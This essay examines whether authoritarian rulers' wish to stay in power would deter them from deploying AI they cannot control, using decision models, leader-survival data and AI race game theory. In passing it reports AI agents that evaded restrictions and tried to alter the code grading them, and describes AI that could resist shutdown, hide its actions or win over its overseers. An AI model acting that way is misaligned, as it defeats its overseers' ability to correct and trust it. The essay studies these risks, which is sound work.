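# Does the wish to stay in power keep authoritarian governments from using AI they cannot control?

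## What is the argument that even dictators will avoid AI they cannot control?

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) believe that no ruler, however ruthless, will knowingly use an AI system he cannot control, because it could end his rule. They are usually answering critics of proposals to slow down or ban the most powerful AI, who object that China, Russia or North Korea would carry on regardless because no court, press or electorate can stop their governments. On this view, a dictator's wish to keep his power is enough to hold him back, even without a treaty or any concern for humanity, and it is very safe to assume that he has that wish.

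The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, is a prominent advocate of this argument. He worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human mental abilities. He told Euronews (2024) that countries competing to build it first are in "a suicide race" rather than an arms race, and in his essay *The Hopium Wars* he writes that the only winners of an American race against China would be machines. But he predicted that both governments would impose safety standards to avoid losing power themselves, and would then enforce those standards on the rest of the world, Web Summit reported in *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024).

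Elon Musk says he told senior Chinese leaders during a visit in 2023 that a digital superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, could usurp the power of the Communist Party. He thought they had taken the warning seriously, according to the South China Morning Post. Mike Gallagher, a member of Congress who heard Musk tell the story, was unpersuaded and expected the Party to use AI as an instrument of total control, Futurism reported in *Wake Up Sheeple*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in Shanghai that every country wants to prevent an AI takeover and would gladly share a method for doing so (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that dictators have special reason to be afraid.

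In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international ban on superintelligence. On the book's website, they answer the question *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* with "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that leaders who understood how far everyone is from making a superintelligence follow its operators' intent would have no incentive to rush ahead, and would want a treaty because they feared for their own lives. They use North Korea as a hard case. Its government broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them on its enemies because, they write, it understands that a nuclear holocaust has no winners and its leaders "don't want to die either."

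The argument depends mostly on leaders understanding the danger, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. They grant that a leader who thought great power likely and extinction improbable might be reckless enough to go ahead, and they leave open whether world leaders will come to see the danger as they do. For a leader who does not, they propose a coalition of major powers that would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives, monitor compliance and, as a last resort, use military force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Such a coalition might well restrain a dictator, but it would do so through his fear of a stronger enemy, whereas the argument about self-interest relies on his fear of the AI itself.

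### Whose survival, and which decision

Tegmark and Musk appeal to a government's wish to keep power, while Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a leader's wish to stay alive. These two wishes often, but not always, lead to the same choice.

An authoritarian regime is a government in which voters cannot remove the rulers through free and fair elections. Regime survival means that the ruling leader or group stays in power, which can happen or fail to happen separately from the survival of the leader, the state or the population. East Germany lost its leader, its regime and its state at different times within a year. In October 1989 the ruling party removed Erich Honecker and continued to govern. A free election in March 1990 ended the party's rule, but the state lasted until that October, when it became part of West Germany. Its roughly sixteen million inhabitants went on living there.

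An AI disaster could also stop at any of these levels. A system might mislead a leader until his colleagues replaced him, leaving the party in charge, or it might kill everybody. Protecting one level can even mean endangering another. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a hypothetical American government that is close to building superintelligence. The government believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of the system and endanger human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and that either China's system will escape control or the United States will be at China's mercy. A government that cares only about the survival of its own state considers loss of control and being at China's mercy equally bad. It therefore goes ahead, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk, even though it is risking human survival.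 The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind.

Uncontrollable AI is AI that its operators cannot reliably direct, correct or shut down. One reason to expect such systems is that engineers build a modern AI by running a process that tunes the numbers inside it, rather than by writing it line by line. In Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a podcast interview, Soares explains that engineers understand this process but not its result, so a system may end up with drives nobody intended. It may also be hard to shut down. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that developers want an AI that can get past almost any obstacle, and an operator trying to shut it down is an obstacle.

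Hinton told the American broadcaster PBS that a superintelligence would simply talk the person at its off switch out of pressing it. He believes that people will not keep control of any AI much smarter than they are. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) published the interview in translation under the headline *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* ("China understands AI far more deeply than the US government does"). If Hinton is right, a ruler who feared uncontrollable AI would have to do without superintelligence altogether. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

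Loss of control is an event in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it in time. Katzke and Futerman use the phrase more loosely, to mean losing the ability to constrain a system's behaviour. The narrower definition is more useful for thinking about rulers, because a regime may run and benefit from an uncontrollable system for months or years before anything goes wrong.

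Deployment means putting an AI system to work on real tasks, including secret or internal ones. A model that writes software for a security ministry is deployed even if the public never uses it. Before deployment, a regime can build a system, which means training it; store the result, a very large file of numbers, without running it; or test the system by running it in confinement to see how it behaves. A frightened regime could stop at any of these steps.

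Failure is more dangerous in deployment than in testing. When a method of control fails in the laboratory, Soares says, the AI still does not get out and the researchers learn something. In real use the method has to work, because a system that escapes and copies itself may be impossible to recapture. In practice, testing and deployment are not kept fully separate. Hinton told PBS about recent AI agents, well short of superintelligence, that got around their restrictions and tried to break into another company's systems to alter the code that graded them. Soares also remembers people assuring him, about ten years earlier, that only highly trained gatekeepers would ever be allowed to talk to an advanced AI, but companies connected their AIs to the internet as soon as they could.

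Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban building superintelligence because they think nobody could control it once it existed. The claim about dictators is more modest, since a regime that trained a dangerous model, became afraid of it and locked it away would be acting as the argument predicts.

### The five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. It needs five premises.

1. The regime puts its own survival first. Wealth, ideology, national glory and the welfare of the population all come second. Katzke and Futerman make a parallel assumption about states, known in international relations as defensive realism: states act above all to prevent threats to their own survival. The argument about dictators puts the regime in the place of the state.

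2. Loss of control would endanger that survival. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of great powers would, once out of control, threaten the state that built it, as Katzke and Futerman point out. The paper *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* contends that the problem grows with autonomy. A tool bestows power on its user, whereas an increasingly autonomous AI would draw power to itself.

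3. The regime knows this beforehand. It has to see the danger before it deploys the system, since a lesson from the disaster itself may come too late to use. The evidence on what politicians understand points both ways. Hinton said in November 2026 that they had not really grasped the threat. In the same month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

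4. Those who know it make the decision. A regime is made up of many people, and they do not all hear the same things. An engineer's alarm restrains nobody if the order comes from a leader who never heard it. Nor does a leader's caution help much if a general or a company director can switch the system on without asking him.

5. Holding back is not the greater danger to the regime. A ruler may be thoroughly afraid of an AI system and still deploy it, if he is more afraid of what will happen to him without it. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory of winning the global artificial intelligence race* takes this line. Victory, on its account, would be ruinous for a Party whose censors keep even supernatural stories off the screen because they suggest powers beyond its control. But with the Americans and others in the race, Beijing must compete anyway.

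If all five premises hold, the regime will either leave the system off or use it only within limits that keep the danger small. Restraint means making either choice out of fear for oneself. If any premise fails, the regime may still hold back for another reason, such as a shortage of computer chips, but its wish to survive no longer explains the choice.

### The comparison with weapons that spread by themselves

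No government has yet lost power to an AI system, so a historical test of the argument has to rely on similar cases. The usual candidates are weapons that spread by themselves: contagious diseases, and malware (hostile software) that copies itself between computers. Whoever releases such a weapon loses much of his ability to aim it and may be unable to call it back, so it can reach his own soldiers, citizens and computers. Harm that a weapon or operation does to the side that used it is called blowback. If fear of blowback has held back governments with few scruples, the argument about AI gains some support.

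Nuclear weapons are a poorer comparison, although they come up more often. They need people to operate them, as Katzke and Futerman observe, whereas a superintelligence could act autonomously, and much of its military value would come from that autonomy.

Unlike germs and malware, AI is useful every day. A government that renounces plague as a weapon gives up something it would seldom or never have used. A government that renounces a capable AI system gives up the software, research and intelligence reports the system could have produced each week. It also cannot easily remove the danger and keep the usefulness. Soares told Mounk he thinks AI cannot get better at long tasks, such as running a company, and remain the obedient tool many people imagine, because a system that sees a long task through has to behave as if it were driven. He compares hoping for both to wanting a chess program that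 wins its games but still throws away its queen.

AI may also act on aims of its own. Unlike a virus or malware, it could make plans about the people trying to contain it. It might hide what it was doing or win over the official who was supposed to watch it. Jin and Qian report that Hinton, in a speech in Shanghai, compared AI to a tiger cub. The cub's owner can train it not to attack as it grows, or can get rid of it, but Hinton said that getting rid of AI is no longer possible.

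## When does the wish to survive favour holding back, and when does it favour a gamble?

Deploying a dangerous AI system can be more or less risky for a ruler than holding back, depending on how secure he already is, how much the system would help him, and whether he could survive losing control of it. A simple model of one ruler making one decision quantifies these effects.

### A model of the decision

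The model uses four probabilities, all covering the same period, such as the next five years:

- *s* is the chance that the ruler stays in power if he does not deploy the system.
- *b* is the chance that he stays in power if he deploys it and control holds.
- *v* is the chance that he stays in power if he deploys it and loses control.
- *c* is the chance that he loses control, if he deploys it.

After deployment, control holds with probability 1 − *c* and fails with probability *c*, so his overall chance of staying in power is (1 − *c*)*b* + *cv*. He deploys if this is higher than his chance without the system:

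(1 − *c*)*b* + *cv* > *s*

The left side is the same as *b* − *c*(*b* − *v*). Rearranging gives a limit on the risk he will take:

*c* < (*b* − *s*)/(*b* − *v*)

This assumes that *b* is larger than both *s* and *v*. If *b* were no larger than *s*, the system would not improve his chances of staying in power and he would have no reason to deploy it. The numerator, *b* − *s*, is how much the system adds to his chances when it works. The denominator, *b* − *v*, is how much lower his chances are if it escapes his control than if it does not.

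| Ruler | *s* | *b* | *v* | Highest risk he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure; losing control would end his rule | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | about 4 per cent |
| Embattled; losing control would end his rule | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 | 62.5 per cent |
| Secure; he would probably survive losing control | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | about 44 per cent |

A secure ruler who would lose power if he lost control of the AI behaves much as Tegmark and Musk expect. The system can raise his chance of staying in power by at most four percentage points and could end his rule, so he turns it down unless it is very safe. The embattled ruler understands the danger and wants to stay in office as much as the secure ruler does, but he would deploy a system that he thought had a 60 per cent chance of escaping his control. Deploying it would give him a 32 per cent chance of staying in power, against 30 per cent if he did nothing.

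Security alone does not produce restraint either. If the secure ruler expects to survive a loss of control, it would lower his chances of staying in power by only nine points, so even a small benefit justifies a large risk of it. Rulers have survived some blowback of this kind, as when the NotPetya malware, which Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, also hit companies in Russia.

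### A 5 per cent chance of killing everyone

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a leader might be reckless enough to go ahead if the leader believed AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

By the standard of political survival, most rulers who accepted this bet would not be reckless. If success would make a ruler's position unassailable, so that *b* is 1, deploying the system would give him a 95 per cent chance of staying in power, and only a ruler who was already at least that safe would have grounds to refuse. The secure ruler in the table, for whom *b* is 0.99, would narrowly refuse, because his chance is 95 per cent without the system and 94 per cent with it. The embattled ruler would accept, because deploying it would raise his chance from 30 to 76 per cent.

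Yudkowsky and Soares reject these odds, arguing that theory and evidence show that building superintelligence is "straightforwardly" global suicide. If the rulers in the table believed this, *c* would be close to 1 and both would hold back. The model therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about leaders who fully share their view, but it gives much less support to the hope that a moderately worried leader will hold back. The hypothetical American government in *The Manhattan Trap* puts its risk of losing control at 10 per cent, which is more than twice the secure ruler's limit but well within the embattled ruler's.

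A ruler acts on his own estimate of the risk, which may be far from the true figure. Suppose the secure ruler thinks that *c* is 2 per cent when it is really 20. He deploys the system expecting a 97 per cent chance of staying in power, but his actual chance is 79 per cent, compared with the 95 per cent he would have had without it. The same mistake would not change the embattled ruler's decision, since he would deploy the system even at 20 per cent.

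So the ruler with the best reason to hold back also has the least room for error. He has to tell a 2 per cent risk from a 6 per cent one, and nobody has a reliable way of measuring *c* for a new kind of system. His mistakes also don't cancel out. If his advisers misjudge many systems slightly, the ones whose risk they underestimate tend to go into use, while the ones whose risk they overestimate tend to stay switched off.

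### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists call what the embattled ruler does gambling for resurrection, which means taking a risky course because the safe one will almost certainly lead to loss of power. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) examines this behaviour in war, and how a public can make its head of state act as it wishes when he knows far more than it does about a foreign intervention. The public can remove leaders who fail, but a leader who is losing a war and expects to lose office for it may then fight on long after the public would want him to stop, because he already expects to be removed and a late victory might save him.

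In the model, a ruler accepts more risk as *s* falls towards *v*. A ruler who has a 5 per cent chance of lasting the year, and thinks an AI system could raise it to 50 per cent, will accept a risk of up to 90 per cent of losing control of the system. If *s* and *v* are equal, he will accept any risk short of certainty.

Whether real leaders are ever in this position depends on what happens to them when they fall. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) collected data on 2,130 leaders of 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. He recorded how each one left office and whether, within a year, the leader had gone into exile, been imprisoned or died violently. He called an exit regular if it followed the country's rules or conventions, such as an election defeat or a retirement, and irregular if it broke them, such as a coup, a revolt or an assassination.

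About 8 per cent of the leaders who left office in a regular way suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 per cent of those who left irregularly. Of the irregular group, 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent went to prison and 18 per cent were killed. This simple comparison does not prove that the manner of leaving caused the punishment, but Goemans gives a plausible reason why it would. People who have just seized power want to make sure that the old leader cannot take it back.

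Goemans also estimated that an autocrat's risk of losing office irregularly was roughly 3 per cent after one year in office and 14 per cent after five. The risk was about six to eight points higher for autocrats who had themselves come to power irregularly. These figures are averages over most of the twentieth century and leave out illness and old age, but they suggest that a realistic *s* over five years is roughly 0.86 for an ordinary autocrat. If an AI system could raise that to 0.99, and losing control would be fatal, he would accept up to about a 13 per cent risk of losing control. An autocrat who had seized power in a coup would accept about 20 per cent. Both would take the bet that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

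### Do threatened leaders really gamble?

Goemans used his data to test the old idea that leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad. He treated regular and irregular removal as separate risks and estimated how conflict affected each. Leaders who started a conflict were less likely to lose office irregularly than leaders who stayed at peace. He suggests this may be because the officers best placed to overthrow them were busy at the front.

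His main example is Idi Amin of Uganda. In 1978 Amin was purging his inner circle, and parts of his army rebelled. When the surviving rebels fled into Tanzania, Amin sent troops after them. His exiled predecessor, Milton Obote, called the invasion "a desperate measure" to save Amin from the failure of his plots against his own army. But Tanzanian forces and Ugandan dissidents marched on Kampala the following year, and Amin fled.

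In Goemans's estimates for mixed regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features, the case for a gamble depends heavily on the consequences of failure. A leader of such a regime who took power irregularly and stayed at peace had a 33 per cent chance of irregular removal within five years. Starting an international crisis and winning it cut this to about 19 per cent. Losing the crisis raised it by only about four percentage points, but losing a war raised it to 62 per cent. Under the model, a crisis that could not turn into a war would be worth starting even with a 78 per cent chance of losing. If defeat meant losing a war, the leader should go ahead only if he thought the chance of defeat was below about 33 per cent. The calculation is rough because the evidence that winning a crisis helps a leader is statistically weak, and leaders who choose to start conflicts may differ from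 those who do not.

Goemans thinks his results refute Downs and Rocke's version of the gamble, because it assumes that defeat leaves a doomed leader no worse off. The losing leaders he studied were worse off, because defeat made violent removal, and the punishment that usually follows it, more likely. He still concludes that leaders who fear a coup may take gambles that others would avoid. His finding rules out the extreme case in which a leader has nothing left to lose. A ruler with a 30 per cent chance of surviving has something to lose, but in the model he gambles anyway if the prize is big enough.

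There is also evidence that insecurity makes leaders more cautious. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace Through Insecurity*, found that leaders at greater risk of losing office started fewer international conflicts overall. This is a serious problem for any simple rule that desperate rulers gamble. One possible explanation is that a foreign conflict often does little about the threat a leader faces. The same would be true of many AI systems. A system that will improve the economy in six years is of little use to a ruler whose generals are plotting against him now. If an AI raised the embattled ruler's chance of survival only from 30 to 35 per cent, he would accept a risk of no more than 14 per cent.

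Rulers also have safer ways to stay in power. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, studied governments around the world from 1962 to 2000 and found that those more vulnerable to a coup started more disputes. But the tendency was weaker where rulers had taken other measures against coups, such as setting up rival armed forces to watch the army or, in autocracies, spending more to keep the army content. Such measures, known as coup-proofing, raise *s* directly. A ruler who can save himself by paying his officers more has less need to bet on an AI he may not be able to control. But *s* can also fall for reasons outside his control, including a rival's AI programme.

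Blame for the original decision also affects whether a leader gambles. Croco (2011) argues in *The Decider's Dilemma* that publics punish leaders for losing a war mainly when they hold them responsible for getting the country into it, so a leader who inherited the war can end it more safely. In a dissertation on civil wars, Prorok argues that leaders who bear the blame for a war have an incentive to prolong a losing one in the hope that it turns in their favour. AI could create the same incentive after deployment. A ruler who had personally ordered his ministries to rely on a system might keep it running after the first signs of trouble, because switching it off would mean admitting his mistake, whereas a successor could switch it off and blame him.

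In *War and Punishment* (2000), a study of the First World War, Goemans argued that leaders' expectations about their own fate affected how long they fought. In his account, democracies and full autocracies tend to withdraw from wars they are losing, while mixed regimes tend to fight on in the hope of reversing their losses. Some mixed regimes are authoritarian in the sense used here, since they hold elections that the rulers cannot lose. If his argument carries over to AI, a government of that kind could be more likely to gamble on AI it cannot control than a dictatorship with a firm grip on its army and police.

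### A safe way out

A ruler who can retire in comfort has less reason to gamble than one who expects prison or execution. Exile used to offer many rulers such a retirement. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera, and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia.

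The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric argues that international justice has made exile less attractive. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, while he was visiting London. Krcmaric finds that after that, leaders responsible for atrocities went into exile less often and civil conflicts lasted longer. He contrasts Amin with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who fought to the death in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary. Some leaders still go into exile. Bashar al-Assad of Syria fled to Russia in 2024 as rebels approached Damascus, according to Africanews' *Madagascar's president joins growing list of ousted leaders* (2025).

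The model so far treats every way of losing power as equally bad, so it cannot show why exile matters. Extinction is worse for a ruler than exile in Saudi Arabia. The formula can allow for this if the numbers measure how much he values each outcome, with 1 for keeping office, 0 for losing it in the ordinary way, and a negative number, *v*, for being killed by an AI along with everyone else. Suppose he thinks the step from losing office to extinction is as bad as the step from keeping office to losing it. Then *v* is −1, and the embattled ruler's limit drops from 62.5 per cent to about 28 per cent. If he thinks the first step is nine times as bad as the second, *v* is −9 and his limit is about 5 per cent.

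In Goemans's data, about four in five leaders who lost office irregularly were still alive a year later, so a ruler facing a coup usually still has a lot to lose. This is the best reason to think that Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal to a leader's fear of death is stronger than Tegmark's appeal to his love of power. It also means that a credible offer of safe exile could make such a ruler more careful with AI.

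A ruler who is certain that his successors will shoot him is harder to deter, since an AI could do no worse to him personally. Concern for his heirs may still deter him. Yudkowsky and Soares write of leaders who expect "themselves and their children" to die, and a coup that kills a ruler will often spare his children, while extinction would kill them too. Real concern for the nation would also make him more cautious, although a ruler who believed that AI would make his country great might see more to gain from it. Some rulers may hardly distinguish between losing power and losing their lives. Gaddafi turned down a safe retirement and died, so a *v* of 0 may have been close to right for him.

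### Time, limits and other people

A ruler's choice may also depend on how far ahead he looks. By Goemans's averages, an autocrat has about a 97 per cent chance of avoiding irregular removal over one year and an 86 per cent chance over five. Suppose an AI system would raise either figure to 99 per cent but would end his rule if it escaped, and that it has a 1 per cent chance of escaping within one year and a 20 per cent chance within five. Deploying it would raise his chance from 97 to 98 per cent over one year but lower it from 86 to 79 per cent over five, so a ruler who looks one year ahead would deploy it and one who looks five years ahead would not. A ruler who is ill or elderly, or who expects a coup attempt soon, has reason to take the shorter view.

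He will also face the decision more than once, as new systems arrive. The secure ruler in the table would deploy any system with a 3 per cent risk. If he did so ten times, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing control at least once would be about 26 per cent. A far-sighted ruler would anticipate this and set a stricter limit for each system. A ruler who judged each system separately could take a much larger total risk than he would have accepted had he known it at the start.

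A ruler can also deploy the system partially, for instance by keeping it off the internet or out of the army. Suppose that limited use would give the secure ruler a 97 per cent chance of staying in power if he kept control of the system, and a 0.5 per cent risk of losing control. His overall chance would be about 96.5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if he held back altogether and just over 95 per cent if he deployed it fully at a 4 per cent risk. So fear for himself would probably lead a secure ruler to limit powerful AI rather than give it up. The embattled ruler may do better without limits. If limited use would raise his chance only from 30 to 40 per cent, full deployment would give him 56 per cent even at a 30 per cent risk of losing control.

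These calculations leave out harm to anyone but the ruler. He would give little weight to the risk that an AI might escape and shut down hospitals in a neighbouring country, or kill thousands of his own citizens, if he expected to stay in office afterwards. Even the secure ruler, the most cautious in the model, would accept an almost 4 per cent chance of human extinction to raise his chance of staying in power from 95 to 99 per cent.

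## How does a rival's AI programme change the choice?

The one-ruler model treats *s*, the ruler's chance of staying in power without the AI system, as a fixed number. But if another government is also working on powerful AI, *s* depends on what that government does. A Chinese leader who holds back may be quite safe if the Americans also hold back, but in great danger if they do not. The American government has the same worry about China, so each side has to guess what the other will do before deciding.

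In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman answer Americans who want to race China to superintelligence because they think the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. To give that advantage, the system would have to increase military power very suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual lead, and it would have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. A system that strong would also endanger the state that built it if it escaped control. The sudden increase makes escape more likely, because methods that controlled weaker systems might fail and engineers would have little time to find better ones. A government that expects a larger advantage from winning therefore has more reason to fear losing control of its own system.

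Katzke and Futerman adopt their opponents' assumptions that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put survival first. They do not defend these assumptions or estimate how likely loss of control is. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

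### The two games

The numbers below rank the outcomes for one state, with higher numbers better. The rival ranks them in the same way.

| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the state thinks there is a probability *q* that the rival will race. In the trust dilemma its expected payoffs are:

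Holding back: 4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 4 − 3*q*

Racing: 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q*

If a state would rather hold back when its rival does, racing is better only if *q*, the chance that the rival races, is more than 50 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3 − 2*q* and racing is worth 4 − 2*q*, so racing is better by one point however likely the rival is to race.

The 50 per cent figure depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, so it should race only if it thinks there is more than an 89 per cent chance that its rival will race. They infer that inspections that are far from perfect could still keep both sides from racing.

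This is too optimistic for states that care only about survival and regard being at a rival's mercy as no better than extinction. Suppose such a state is safe if both sides hold back, each side has an even chance of winning if both race, and the loser does not survive. If the winner has a probability *c* of losing control, which would be fatal for both, the state should race whenever *q*, the probability that the rival races, is above 2*c*/(1 + *c*). At a 10 per cent risk of losing control, it should race if it thinks the rival is more than 18 per cent likely to race. The game is still a trust dilemma, but holding back takes a lot of trust.

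In a trust dilemma, each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. A ruler who cares about keeping office may not be in one, because mutual restraint protects him from the rival's AI but not from his own generals. An embattled ruler with a 30 per cent chance of staying in power would raise it to 56 per cent by racing alone, even with a 30 per cent risk of losing control of the AI. He would therefore race even if he were certain that the rival would not. If losing the race would also end his rule, he is in a prisoner's dilemma. A secure ruler facing the same risk of losing control would prefer mutual restraint.

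### Which beliefs decide the game

The two games differ only in whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, reduce this to one comparison. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme, and one of them is sure to build AGI first. Being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of still being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which here stands for the expected harm from accidents, misuse and war. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

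(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating raises the chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent, the gain is 2. If both governments expect the shared loss *c* to exceed 2, mutual restraint becomes stable. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will always accelerate too, because it will suffer *c* either way.

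The commentator Hunter Ash has argued that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. He says a nuclear power can build its weapons without firing them, but people who fear AI think building it is the same act as firing a weapon. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, replies with a calculation. If *W* is the value of victory and *D* is the harm from doom, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint once the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter on the post observed that a leader might also hope superintelligence would save him from dying of old age. This could make *W* very large for an ageing dictator.

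*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down to make its AI safer always loses if the other carries on. The formula has no term for catastrophe, so the paper comes close to assuming its conclusion. It leaves catastrophe out on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, whereas misaligned AI is a future one. That reasoning is more persuasive, and a ruler who looks only a year ahead might well share it.

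Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a state which races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. By their formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, where even a small lead usually decides the result, both race if they put the harm below about 1.6. If they put it between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does too. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. States with unequal capabilities may not face the same incentives as each other.

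If one state is so far ahead that it would win nine times out of ten with equal effort, and both rate the harm from losing control at between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader would probably win anyway, so it has little reason to take risks, while the laggard sees racing as its only chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. An authoritarian government might therefore race because it is behind, even if it fears losing control as much as its democratic rival does.

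Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, believe that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They rely mostly on open letters, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that Western governments have set up, which are weak evidence of how a dictator sees it.

Governments can also change course during a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster grows as the leading firm's capabilities move further beyond what safety research can handle. The firms always end up racing when the risk is low and cannot keep racing when it is high. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can last. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to competition between the United States and China.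 Restraint is easier for players who care more about the future, so it should again be easier for rulers who expect to be in office for a long time.

### How much safety does a race cost?

Governments in a race also have to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice, and many later race models build on it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

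A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. For two teams and *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

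| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Only its own capability | 33 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42 per cent | 23 per cent |

Enmity makes teams give up safety because they have more to lose if the other side wins. Information is dangerous because a team that knows the race is close can cut safety in response. If both capabilities are known and enmity is 1, the leading team's safety level will be only as high as its lead. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, cannot adjust its safety level to the gap. With only two teams, cutting safety would then raise its chance of winning too little to justify the extra risk. More competitors can change that, and with five teams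 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent even when no capabilities are known.

A regime that cares only about staying in power, and expects a rival's victory to end its rule, has an enmity of 1. In this model it never considers disaster worse than defeat, which is why it will take such large risks. Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to be worse than losing, which makes a trust dilemma possible in their model.

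*Racing to the Precipice* is purely theoretical, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests a simplified race experimentally and links unsafe choices to falling behind. In each round of the game, the unsafe option earns more points, whatever the other player does. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose the unsafe option can expect 68 each if nothing goes wrong, but they build up a risk of losing everything. Once that risk passes about 13 per cent, both would do better by playing safe throughout, although the unsafe option remains tempting in every round.

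### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that fears losing the race can also sabotage its rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to do this and want to turn it into a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival keeps control of the AI or loses it. The state should therefore be ready to disable the project, starting with spying and covert tampering and escalating if necessary to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. Their main example of a project that would justify this is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

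Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that fear of AI would hold governments back. They compare the attitude in a future AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials might accept a risk of losing control above 10 per cent rather than fall behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

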